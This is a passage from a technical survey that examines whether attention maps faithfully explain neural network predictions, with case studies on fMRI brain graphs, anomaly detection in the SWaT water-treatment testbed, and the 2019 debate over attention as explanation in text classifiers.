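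*Attention over Scene Graphs* (Barros, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) classifies indoor scenes as a step towards helping police identify images of child sexual abuse. Police officers ran the software that turns the images into graphs, so the researchers never saw the images. The two-layer graph attention network reached a balanced accuracy of 81.27 per cent on eight types of room and 74.27 per cent on the police data. Barros and colleagues describe the approach as having "inherent explainability", and support this with lists of the "most influential" objects and relations for each type of room, compiled from the attention weights.

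Some of the entries look right, such as sink and toilet at the top of the list for bathrooms. Others are hard to accept as explanations. The relations "has", "on" and "in front of" are among the top five for all eight room types, and "window" is among the top ten objects for seven of them. The label for objects that the software failed to recognise is also in the top ten for seven room types. Entries that are influential for nearly every room type do little to distinguish one type from another. The lists may partly reflect how common things are, since adding up the weights over many images would raise the rank of any object that appears in most of them.

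Barros and colleagues built the lists from correct predictions only, but an investigator would most need an explanation when the system is wrong. Its most frequent error is mistaking a child's room for an ordinary bedroom.

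## Brain networks scanned over time

When volunteers have their brains scanned during a timed task, the experimenters know when they were doing the task and when they were resting, so the peaks of an attention map can be compared with that schedule. The driving clips did not allow this check. *Learning Dynamic Graph Representation of Brain Connectome with Spatio-Temporal Attention* (Kim, Ye and Kim, 2021) reports this comparison for STAGIN, a graph network with attention over both brain regions and time.

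### From a scan to a sequence of graphs

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds. STAGIN uses one time series for each of 400 brain regions. The scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds, and a window of 50 images, or 36 seconds, moves along the scan three images at a time, so each window shares 94 per cent of its images with the next. Within each window, STAGIN correlates every pair of regions and turns the strongest 30 per cent of the correlations into edges. Each window therefore produces one graph, with brain regions as nodes instead of cars and lanes, and "active together" as the only relation.

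Each region $v$ starts with the vector

$$x_v(t) = W\,[\,e_v \,\|\, \eta(t)\,]$$

where $e_v$ identifies the region and $\eta(t)$ is the hidden state of a recurrent network. That network has processed the signals of all 400 regions from the start of the scan to the end of window $t$. Every region gets the same $\eta(t)$, so within one window the regions initially differ only in their identity. Their connections come in through four rounds of message passing.

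After each round, a readout multiplies every region's vector by a weight between 0 and 1 and averages the results. Kim and colleagues propose two ways to compute the weights. Let $h_i$ be the vector of region $i$, $D$ its length, and $\bar h$ the plain average of all the region vectors. The graph-attention readout (GARO) compares each region with that average:

$$z_i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{(W_q \bar h)^T (W_k h_i)}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

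The squeeze-excitation readout (SERO) computes the weights of all the regions at once from the average alone:

$$z = \text{sigmoid}\big(W_2\, \sigma(W_1 \bar h)\big)$$

The sigmoid maps each region's number to a value between 0 and 1 separately, so the values don't have to add up to a fixed total as they would under a softmax.

The readout produces one vector per window. A Transformer processes this sequence and computes a softmax weight for every pair of windows, which gives a square table. Averaging the weights that each window receives from all the windows turns this table into a timeline.

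### The match with the task schedule

The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection covering more than a thousand healthy young adults. STAGIN predicted a person's sex from scans taken at rest with about 88 per cent accuracy. From scans taken during tasks, it identified with about 99 per cent accuracy which of seven tasks the person was doing, such as a language or working-memory task.

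For the task scans, Kim and colleagues averaged the temporal attention over all subjects and plotted it against the task schedule. The average followed the task blocks. They also used a general linear model, a regression relating each region's attention to the task, to identify regions, and found that these agreed with known brain networks. They regard this as further support for the method.

This is better evidence than one plausible collision clip. In training, the network received only one label per scan, the name of the task, and no information about when the blocks began or ended. Nothing in the training objective rewarded the attention for following the blocks. The average would have shown if the weights were flat or favoured the last windows of every scan. The schedule was also fixed before anyone drew a map, so nobody could adjust their idea of a sensible result to fit the map. The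 wiring of the water plant in the next case has the same advantage.

The regions a model highlights can also differ from those known from neuroscience. *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2024) selected the 40 regions with the highest weights for each of several models, using task scans from the same project. Some models picked out regions related to the task, but the selections were scattered and did not entirely match established activation patterns. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a self-attention model for classifying sleep stages whose explanations were only partly consistent with known biomarkers.

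*Biologically Plausible Brain Graph Transformer* (2025) builds the brain's functional modules into the attention mechanism. On scans from a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the model's average heatmap aligned better with the known modules than the heatmaps of two other models. The mechanism was designed to produce this alignment, so the alignment is weak evidence about what the predictions depended on.

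### What an average over subjects can show

The average map can follow the schedule closely even if hardly any individual map does. Suppose a task block raises a window's attention by 0.01, a rest period lowers it by 0.01, and everything else in a person's scan adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal amounts of task and rest, the schedule then explains 1 per cent of the variance in that person's map. If the other variation is independent between people, averaging over 1,000 people divides its variance by 1,000, and the schedule explains 91 per cent of the variance in the average map. A doctor or researcher looking at one person's timeline would see almost only the other variation.

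The attention weights may also match the task schedule for a simpler reason: they are computed from a brain signal that follows the task blocks. Once a thousand people are averaged, many functions of that signal will follow the schedule, possibly including the attention of a network with random parameters. The match was therefore more likely than it first appears, though not guaranteed. Repeating the analysis with an untrained network, or with one trained on shuffled task labels, would show how much of the match comes from learning.

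Even if all of it came from learning, the windows with high weights may not have determined the output. A person in the language task does language exercises throughout the scan, so the network may be able to recognise the task from almost any window. Researchers could test this directly by deleting the most attended windows and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random windows.

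The timing is also less precise than it looks in the plot. Each block of movement in the project's motor task lasts 12 seconds, so one 36-second window can cover more than one block. $\eta(t)$ can also carry earlier activity into later windows, as the hidden states do in the lane-change system, so a peak may reflect activity from before its window began.

### What a region weight depends on

SERO has its own problem, because a region's vector affects that region's weight only through the average over all regions, to which it contributes one part in 400. For example, take two regions whose vectors are single numbers, 4 for region A and 0 for region B. Suppose SERO turns their average, 2, into weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The readout is then (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) / 2 = 1.8.

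Swapping the two values, so that A holds 0 and B holds 4, leaves the average at 2. The weights and the heatmap therefore stay the same, but the readout falls to 0.2. Region A is bright in both cases, though it contributes nothing after the swap. GARO instead computes each weight from the region's own vector, so the weights would move with the values and the readout would stay at 1.8.

Message passing blurs the region maps of both versions. Each graph has 30 per cent of all possible edges, so a region has about 120 neighbours on average. After two rounds of message passing, the region's vector may contain information from most of the brain.

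The shared vector $\eta(t)$ also complicates a deletion test, because the signal of a region removed from the graph still reaches every other region through $\eta(t)$. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) fully deletes regions from a different attention-based fMRI model. It sorts 379 regions into nine groups, such as early visual or cerebellar, then removes one group at a time from every attention layer and from the final pooling, and rescales the remaining pooling weights. This is equivalent to deleting the regions from the input, because regions in that model affect one another only through attention. For STAGIN, we would also have to remove the region's signal before the recurrent network processes it.

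### Agreement with earlier studies

Most later work on brain graphs relies on comparison with the literature. *Information Bottleneck-Guided Adaptive Hypergraph Transformer for Brain Disease Diagnosis* (2026) averages attention maps over groups of people and finds high weights in the sensorimotor network for autism and in the default mode network, which is most active at rest, for Alzheimer's disease. It cites earlier studies that reported reduced connectivity in the same places. *A Brain Graph Foundation Model* (2025) takes the difference between the average maps of patients and healthy people as proof that the model doesn't rely on "noise or dataset-specific artifacts". But attention is computed from the input, so if the patients' scans differ for an irrelevant reason, such as a different scanner, the maps can differ too.

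Agreement with the literature is a much looser test of a map than agreement with a task schedule. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 studies that used graph networks to classify psychiatric disorders and reported which brain features mattered. Most of the models performed well, but the features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, and only a small subset of regions recurred. The studies usually checked their features by looking for earlier papers with similar findings, a method Chan and colleagues call subjective and inconsistent. If such different maps can all find support in the literature, that support is weak evidence that a map is right.

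They also describe a graph attention network for Parkinson's disease in which the weights varied significantly across attention heads, and note that it is unclear how to reconcile the differences.

Resting scans have no task blocks, so their temporal maps can't be compared with a schedule. *Spatio-Temporal Attention in Multi-Granular Brain Chronnectomes for Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2022) adapts STAGIN to autism and interprets its temporal weights as the importance of each moment in the scan. *D-GATNet* (2026) does much the same for ADHD, with resting scans from 194 people, and expects the weights to help identify potential biomarkers. The match that Kim and colleagues found on task scans doesn't carry over to these maps, because a different network produced them from a different kind of scan.

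### Deletion tests on brain graphs

Kang, Elisabet and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment*, tested attention by deletion. They used near-infrared light instead of fMRI to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 83 people: 27 healthy, 37 with mild cognitive impairment and 19 with Alzheimer's disease. Each of the 48 measurement channels was a node, and a graph attention network classified the graphs into the three groups. Its average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each group equally, was 0.846.

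Kang and colleagues averaged the attention over the heads and deleted the 10 per cent of edges with the highest weights. Macro-F1 fell by 0.231. Deleting the same number of random edges, repeated 1,000 times, lowered it by only 0.026 on average. This random control, which most attention maps lack, is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on the highlighted edges.

One remaining alternative explanation is that deleting the edges with the highest weights isolates nodes more often than random deletion does. The highest weights in a graph attention network tend to be on edges into nodes with few neighbours, so deleting those edges can cut a node off from the graph almost completely. A control that deletes random edges into nodes with equally few neighbours would separate the effect of isolating nodes from the effect of removing highly weighted edges.

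The highlighted edges also changed from one training run to the next. Kang and colleagues trained the network on five different splits of the data and compared the top edges by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.104. If the sets were the same size, this means two runs shared about 19 per cent of their top edges, even though they had about three quarters of their training data in common. If the sets were the top tenth of a fixed list of edges, chance would give an index of about 0.05. A map can therefore be faithful to each trained network without reliably showing which edges matter in the disease.

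They respond to this by keeping the edges that recur in at least three of the five runs, and a test with shuffled diagnoses suggests that these edges recur more often than they would by chance. They also report that the attention maps closely matched the connections found in a statistical comparison of the groups, but this argument is weaker because the statistics for this network were computed from the same attention weights.

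*Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction* runs a fuller deletion test on brain graphs, but for explanation methods other than attention. It deletes 10 to 80 per cent of the edges to test whether they are necessary for the prediction, and separately keeps only those edges to test whether they are sufficient. GNNExplainer, which learns which edges to mask, did better on both tests than integrated gradients, random selection and a method based on Shapley values. The same protocol would work for attention weights.

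### Other comparisons

A graph of genes gave the opposite result to Kang and colleagues' test. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* ranked genes by attention and by how much the model's predictions changed when the genes' inputs were perturbed. The two rankings were negatively correlated, by as much as −0.57. Several genes with high attention were broadly correlated with markers for unrelated types of blood cell, so the attention may have tracked a technical difference between the samples. The same problem could arise in brain scans, since head movement and scanner type can affect many regions at once.

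Retraining a network without its attention tests whether attention is needed. *Neuroprobe* (2025) did this for a graph network that decodes recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Over 15 tasks, the average AUC within a recording session was 0.586 with attention and 0.570 without it, where 0.5 is chance. A simple linear model reached 0.668. The small drop suggests that attention helped a little, but an attention map from this network would explain a model that captured less of the signal than the linear one did.

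Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, found a similar weakness in message passing. They trained graph networks on four large fMRI datasets and varied how many edges they kept in the graphs. For standard designs, including the graph attention network, performance declined as they added edges. The node vectors also became more alike, and greater similarity went with worse predictions. Han and colleagues attribute this to the usual node features, which list a region's correlations with every other region and so overlap heavily even before message passing. STAGIN uses different features and a training penalty that discourages similar node vectors, so it may be less affected.

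Han and colleagues' own model combines a linear pathway with a graph attention pathway. On scans from more than 7,000 people, its predictions of fluid intelligence had a correlation of 0.358 with the true scores, against 0.348 for the best competing model. The attention map highlighted connections within known brain systems, while the linear weights were spread more evenly and could be positive or negative. Han and colleagues treat the two maps as complementary, but each describes only its own pathway, and neither shows how much that pathway contributed to a prediction. Switching off one pathway at a time would measure that contribution.

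Perturbation scores depend on the model too. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers that don't use attention on the same fMRI data from 403 people with autism and 468 without. The classifiers differed only in how they measured the distance between two people's correlation matrices, and their AUCs were 0.709 and 0.718. When they perturbed one brain region at a time, the two classifiers' rankings of the regions shared a common core but differed in many places. An attention map that disagrees with a perturbation ranking from another model may therefore still explain its own model correctly, and the comparison is informative only when both come from the same trained network.

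## Alarms in a water treatment plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working purification plant built for research on attacks against industrial control systems. It treats about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, using 51 sensors, pumps and valves. Its 2015 dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 staged attacks, in which researchers falsified sensor readings or took control of pumps and valves. Engineers have documented how the parts of the plant affect one another, so an attention map can be compared with those known effects, just as the attention maps for the brain scans could be compared with the task schedule.

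*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. Its model, STA-GNN, raises an alarm when the plant behaves unusually and draws the links around the devices involved. Operators need this kind of help because detecting an anomaly does not identify the device the attacker manipulated, as Fung, Zeng and Bauer point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024).

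### From readings to an alarm

Each of the 51 devices is a node. The model processes windows of six ten-second readings and computes new edges for each window.

It begins with attention over time, separately for each device. Every step in the window takes a weighted sum over itself and the earlier steps, and the model then averages the results into one vector for the device:

$$h_i = \text{LN}\Big(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=1}^{W}\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s\Big)$$

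$W$ is the number of steps, $v_s$ is a learned transformation of the reading at step $s$, $\alpha_{ts}$ is the weight of step $s$ at step $t$, and LN rescales the vector. Next comes attention between devices. Leaving aside the multiple heads, the weight of device $j$ for device $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^{T} k_j}{\sqrt{d}\,T} + h_i^{T} h_j + \lambda\, s_{ij}\right)$$

The first term is a learned score, in which $q_i$ and $k_j$ are transformations of the two devices' vectors, $d$ is their length, and $T$ is a learned number that controls how even the weights are. The second term is large if the two devices have behaved alike in the last minute. The third is the same for every window. It comes either from learned device vectors or from a graph of the plant that the researchers supply, called a structural prior. The model learns the term's strength $\lambda$.

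For each device, the model keeps the six highest weights, uses them to compute a weighted sum of the other devices' vectors, and adds a multiple of the device's own vector. A small network then reconstructs the device's reading from the result. Since the model trains only on normal data, it should reconstruct normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The device's error is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the actual reading (on/off signals use a different formula), and the plant's score is the average error over all devices. The alarm goes off when this score jumps by more than a threshold. Koistinen and colleagues set the threshold so that normal data would cross it about once in a thousand windows, or once every three hours.

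For each alarm, they list the three devices with the largest errors and draw the strongest attention edges to and from them. The errors therefore identify the suspect devices, and the attention weights only show how those devices are linked to the rest of the plant. Deng and Hooi used errors and attention weights in the same way in the earlier model that inspired STA-GNN (*Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, 2021). In their example from a water distribution testbed, the attacker had falsified a flow meter, but the largest error was at a valve. The attention weights then showed which sensors were most closely related to the valve.

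### What the map leaves out

The explanation omits the attention weights over time. We could add up the weight that each step receives to make a timeline, but it would be misleading. Each step can attend only to itself and earlier steps, so early steps receive weight from more steps than late ones do. If the model spread its attention evenly at every step, the first of the six readings would receive 41 per cent of the total weight and the last only 3 per cent, so the timeline would show a strong preference for old readings that the model had not learned.

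The links also describe only part of what produces an alarm. They show where a reconstruction came from, but the alarm depends on the gap between that reconstruction and the actual reading. A strong link may have supplied the part of the reconstruction that was correct. The device's own vector also reaches the reconstruction without passing through any link.

Koistinen and colleagues tested a simpler version without attention over time. It detected 11 attacks, compared with 15 for the full model, at the threshold that gave the best F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. They did not report results for a version without attention between devices, which is the attention they show the operator.

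### Checking the links against the plant's documentation

They checked the maps on the physical readings and on network traffic between the plant's controllers and computers, including the payload (the content of the messages). For the network traffic, the nodes are nine network addresses instead of 51 devices.

| Data | Attacks that raised an alarm | Correctly located | Links correct or partly correct |
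|---|---|---|---|
| Physical readings | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Network traffic with payload | 22 | 15 | 14 |

On the physical readings, an attack counted as correctly located if an attacked device was among the three suspects of at least one alarm. Three devices chosen at random from 51 would include a given device about 6 per cent of the time, so locating 15 out of 20 attacks is a good result, even allowing for attacks that raised several alarms. But this result comes from the reconstruction errors, and a method can also locate attacks without attention. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports correctly identifying at least one attacked device in 22 of 36 attacks in the same dataset, including the pump P102 in attack 2, which was not among STA-GNN's suspects. The two counts are not directly comparable, because STA-GNN's covers only attacks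 that raised an alarm.

The figures for the links are less clear. In their appendix, Koistinen and colleagues grade the links for all 20 attacks on the physical readings as correct in 8 cases, partly correct in 12 and wrong in none. The 12 in their summary matches only the partly correct cases, but the 14 for the network data combines 7 correct and 7 partly correct. Counting the physical readings the same way would give 20 out of 20.

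A perfect score would be more impressive if the grading were stricter. A map could count as partly correct if it had the right devices but the wrong direction, skipped a device along the path, or identified only the right region of the plant. Plausible links that nobody could confirm from the documentation also counted as partly correct. If the 51 devices were spread evenly over the six stages, a random link would stay within one stage about 15 per cent of the time, and a graph of ten random links would contain at least one such link about 80 per cent of the time. Some random graphs might therefore have passed as partly correct.

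The researchers graded the maps themselves. They describe themselves as non-experts on the plant, and they knew which device the attacker had manipulated when they interpreted each map. Mixing in maps from other attacks, or maps with shuffled links, would have shown whether they could tell the right map from a wrong one. They did reject some maps, grading 8 of the 22 from the network data as wrong, in several cases because the attention was spread evenly over all the controllers.

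### The attack on a pressure sensor

The main example is an attack on DPIT301, a sensor that measures a pressure difference. The first digit of a device's number gives its stage, so this sensor is in stage 3. The attackers set its reading above 40 kilopascals, which made the plant repeatedly start its backwash, a cleaning cycle. Normal operation stopped, and water accumulated in the stage 3 tank while the level in the stage 4 tank fell.

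Koistinen and colleagues write that the model took seven minutes to detect the attack on DPIT301 because errors at other devices dominated at first. The alarm they analyse in the appendix came almost 14 minutes into the attack, about two minutes before it ended. The suspected devices were DPIT301 and two devices in stage 6, the flow meter FIT601 and the pump P602. The attention graph linked FIT601 and DPIT301 in both directions, although they are far apart in the plant. Koistinen and colleagues present this as a success because they consider the attack known to make the pumps P601 and P602 malfunction.

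However, the source they cite for this result is a study of another model. Wang and colleagues trained a graph network on data from the same plant, and it flagged P601 during this attack, which they treat as an error. Their explanation method traced the error from DPIT301 through P602, which controls the backwash, to P601. The connection between DPIT301 and P602 is real, because a high pressure reading starts the backwash. But since flagging P601 was an error, its appearance in an explanation is not evidence of how the plant works.

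The arrows are also hard to read as causes. According to Koistinen and colleagues, DPIT301 receives the most attention in the graph, which fits its role as the attacked device. The pressure sensor PIT502 also receives attention, from FIT601, DPIT301 and P602, which they take as a sign that it was affected later, downstream. They therefore interpret incoming arrows as marking the origin of the disturbance at one sensor and its result at another. An operator who did not already know which device was attacked could not tell the origin from the result by looking at the arrows.

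The connection between stages 3 and 6 is not specific to this attack. FIT601 also has a strong link to MV303, a valve in stage 3, in the maps for two attacks on stage 1, one on a tank's level sensor (attack 33) and one on the pumps P101 and P102 (attack 35). Koistinen and colleagues suggest that the effects of the attack on the pumps spread through the plant to these devices. But the alarm is timed only four seconds after the attack began, in data with one reading every ten seconds. It seems more likely that the plant was starting a backwash, and that the model links these devices whenever a backwash starts. Maps from ordinary backwash cycles in the week without attacks would show whether it does.

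### Devices that behave alike

When Koistinen and colleagues ran the model without a structural prior, the attention often linked pumps or valves that behaved alike but were far apart and had no causal connection. Such links are likely because the term $h_i^T h_j$ in the weight formula raises the weight between two devices whose recent behaviour is similar, whatever the reason. For example, two pumps that both switch on when the plant starts up can each help the model reconstruct the other.

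Their prior connects all the devices within a stage and adds links between stages based on a description of the plant. With a stronger prior, the meaningless links disappeared from their example, an attack on the water-quality sensor AIT504. Koistinen and colleagues conclude that attention can work well when sensible assumptions about the system guide it.

The prior changes the link scores before the softmax, so adding $b$ to a link's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^b$. For example, the model might reconstruct a pump in stage 1 from two other devices. A level sensor in the same stage has a score of 1, and a pump in stage 5 that happens to switch at the same times has a score of 2.

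| Device | Score | Weight without prior | Prior | Weight with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor, stage 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Pump, stage 5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.12 |

The data still support a stronger link to the distant pump, but the map now shows a strong link to the level sensor. In practice, training with the prior in place would also change the learned scores.

The prior and the standard for grading the links both come from descriptions of the plant. If the researchers supply the wiring and the map then matches it, the match mainly shows that the prior was strong enough to produce it. The problem also affects the 20 graded attacks, because Koistinen and colleagues kept a simple prior in the model. That prior favours links within a stage, and a map counted as partly correct if it found the right part of the plant. A link between distant stages, such as the one between DPIT301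 and FIT601, is better evidence, provided the prior did not already contain it. Researchers could keep the test meaningful by leaving some documented links out of the prior and checking whether the attention recovers them.

*GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for Deng and Hooi's model on the same plant. With a graph of the plant's real layout, the attention during an anomaly at the flow meter FIT401 looked coherent and physically meaningful. With other graphs, it spread over unrelated devices. The paper presents this as better interpretability, but the model can attend only to neighbours in the graph it uses, so with the real layout it cannot highlight an unrelated device.

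According to Koistinen and colleagues' review of earlier work, the paper on PCGAT, another attention model for industrial plants, argues that attention weights learned purely from data need not match the real physical or causal relations in a plant, so they can mislead operators about where an anomaly began and how it spread. The paper also criticises models that allow links between all pairs of sensors as unrealistic, computationally demanding and hard to interpret. This criticism applies to STA-GNN without a prior. PCGAT itself builds the plant's process stages and controllers into its graphs. This may well give operators more useful maps, but it also means that a match between those maps and the plant's structure is weak evidence about what the model learned.

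The prior also has drawbacks. Koistinen and colleagues found that it reduced the number of devices the model flagged in the AIT504 example, and they warn that a strong prior may suppress real connections between distant parts of the plant. This is partly why they kept theirs simple.

### Causes in the plant and causes in the model

The paper's evidence does not fully support its subtitle, "Explaining Causalities with Attention". The model gives a device a high weight if that device helps it reconstruct another one, and an effect can be as helpful as a cause. For example, switching on a pump increases the flow through a pipe, so the pump's state and the flow each help predict the other. An arrow from the flow meter to the pump would therefore be useful to the model even though it reverses the causal direction. Accepting links with the wrong direction as partly correct hides this difference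 between prediction and causation.

Koistinen and colleagues are more careful in their appendix. For the first attack on AIT504, they prefer to call the links "influence pathways" rather than evidence of strict physical causation. For several other attacks, they write that the graphs do not reliably establish the chain of causes, especially when the plant's controllers react to the disturbance.

The dataset would allow a better causal test than the documentation does, because each attack is an experiment in which someone changed one or more devices and recorded what happened to the others. Researchers could list the devices in the order their readings moved away from normal and compare that order with the direction of the arrows. Separating the effects of the attack from ordinary changes in the plant would still be difficult, but the arrows would be tested against what happened during the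 attack rather than what a diagram shows to be possible.

Passing this test would show only that the map describes the plant accurately. Koistinen and colleagues did not test whether the map is also faithful to the model. Testing this would require removing a link, such as the one between DPIT301 and FIT601, and checking whether the reconstruction of FIT601 changes more than it does after removing a random link.

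The links between unrelated pumps looked wrong to anyone who knew the plant, but they may have faithfully shown that the model relied on coincidences. Adding the prior changes the model's computation, so the new map may be just as faithful as the old one, and the model itself may be more sensible.

### Using the maps to find a bad model

Koistinen and colleagues also use the maps to look for faults in a model, which is a more convincing use. They trained a version on NetFlow data, which summarises network traffic without the content of the messages. It detected nine attacks at the strict alarm threshold, but the alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers and the attention edges made no sense. Koistinen and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had recognised the attacks by chance.

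Standard scores can miss this kind of failure. One attack in the dataset lasted nine and a half hours, while most of the others lasted a few minutes, so a model that catches the long attack can get a high F1 score without catching much else. A competing model without attention detected only two attacks, but its F1 score was 0.72, close to STA-GNN's 0.77. Checking which devices a model flags and which links it uses can reveal such problems.

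The NetFlow model may have done better than chance, though. At one false alarm per thousand windows, random alarms would almost certainly hit the long attack. The other 35 attacks lasted roughly ten minutes on average, or 60 windows, so random alarms would hit about two of them. The total would be about three attacks, whereas the model detected nine. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate is rounded and false alarms can come in clusters. Still, the model may have detected that something was wrong without locating it. The strange attention edges are a good reason to distrust its explanations, but they do not prove that its alarms were random.

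The wrong controllers, which came from the reconstruction errors, were probably the stronger evidence. The errors also helped when Koistinen and colleagues applied the 2015 model to attack-free data from 2017. The model raised three or four false alarms an hour, repeatedly from the water-quality sensor AIT201 and a few others, and the researchers concluded that the sensors' normal readings had drifted.

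The attention maps can also be checked without knowledge of the plant. Wang and colleagues observe that attacks that do the same thing should have similar explanations, and they used this to find inconsistencies in a gradient-based method. Attacks 11 and 40 both set the flow meter FIT401 to zero. For attack 11, Koistinen and colleagues name five devices with strong links from FIT401: three flow meters, the level sensor LIT401 and the water-quality sensor AIT402. They also name five for attack 40, but only LIT401 and AIT402 are on both lists. The state of the plant may explain some of the difference, since the attacks took place five days apart. Still, an operator who relied on the map would have looked in partly different places for the consequences of the same attack.

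## Text classifiers and the dispute over attention as explanation

In the driving, brain and water-plant cases, most researchers took the attention weights as the model produced them and asked whether the map looked right. In 2019, researchers in language processing tested the weights more directly by replacing them inside trained text classifiers, and found that the predictions often stayed the same. This started a dispute over whether attention explains anything, and papers on graph networks still cite it. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), for example, reviews the arguments before using attention in its own graph network, and concludes that the question is still open.

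The text classifiers work like the networks in the earlier cases, but with words instead of nodes or time steps. An encoder computes a hidden state for each word, a softmax gives each state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum of the states into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. In most of the experiments, the encoder was a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs in which one processes the text forwards and the other backwards, so the hidden state for any word can contain information about every other word. The heatmap colours each word by the weight on its hidden state.

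### Attention and other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They used Kendall's τ to measure how well attention agreed with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is removed. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of the pairs, and chance gives a τ of about zero. The table shows some of their averages, with a range where the two classes differ. The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

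| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the BiLSTM, attention agreed only weakly with either gradients or leave-one-out scores. One possible reason, which Jain and Wallace acknowledge, is that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose order is arbitrary in any ranking. But this noise should also have kept gradients and leave-one-out scores from agreeing with each other, and those two agreed much better on nearly every dataset. Jain and Wallace leave open whether attention picks out the same few top words as the other measures.

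The figures in the last column are high partly because of how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, and when each word has its own separate state, this makes the gradient for a word proportional to its weight. Leave-one-out scores don't have this problem, because the network recomputes the weights without the removed word. These scores also agreed better with attention when the encoder kept the words separate, by about 0.375 on average, so the mixing of words in the BiLSTM probably explains much of the weak agreement.

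### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even in texts where a single word had held much of the weight.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from zero to about 0.69. In text classification, they allowed the output to change by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum. In one negative film review, the original weight was mostly on "waste". The search moved it to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

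This can happen in two ways. First, the hidden states may differ, but many weighted sums of them have the same total. Suppose a text has three words whose hidden states push the score by 3, 1 and −1. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give a score of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although the two sets put weight on different words. A search can find such a match, but shuffling the first set would change the score to 3 or −1. Second, the BiLSTM may have spread the same information over the whole text, so that each state pushes the score by 1. Every set of weights then gives a score of 1, shuffled or not. The shuffling results are therefore better evidence than the searched weights that the placement of the attention didn't matter.

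Both experiments are easier to pass when the classifier is confident, because the weighted sum can then change a lot without counting as a different prediction. For example, an output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6 before the last step turns it into a probability. Any score below −3.9 gives a probability under 0.02, which is within the allowed change.

The diabetes task was the exception. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and very different weights were hard to find in the search. Jain and Wallace think a few words in those notes are nearly decisive, so moving attention away from them removes the evidence.

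They argue from these experiments that a heatmap is misleading if a very different one could produce the same prediction. In their view, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the negative rating, so readers learn little from seeing either word highlighted. This argument assumes that a good explanation has no equally good alternative. They concede that the search may sometimes find a second valid explanation, and that a merely sufficient explanation could be acceptable for some purposes.

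### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed this assumption in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that attention offers one explanation, not the only one, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first false. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "boring", and either word alone would be enough for a negative rating, a heatmap that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not wrong.

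They also objected to the way Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative weights. In the original network, a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network was trained together with it. Jain and Wallace instead searched for weights separately for each text, without a model to produce them. The search could be expected to succeed, because an average film review has 179 words, which gave it 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve.

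This objection is a good reason not to treat the searched map as a rival explanation, since no user would ever see it. It is a weaker defence of the original map. If randomly shuffling the attention weights barely changes a trained classifier's output, their placement had little effect on that output, whether or not explanations have to be unique.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest replaces the learned attention with equal weights and retrains the classifier. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.938 to 0.899 on another task with hospital notes, about types of anaemia. It hardly fell on two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other, hockey against baseball. They dropped the news tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace's most striking figures, the lowest correlations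 in the table above, came from the hockey and baseball posts, where learned attention hardly improved the score.

Next, they trained eight more classifiers, changing only the random starting values, to see how much attention varies from that alone. It was surprisingly stable on the short review sentences but varied widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those notes were less remarkable than they looked.

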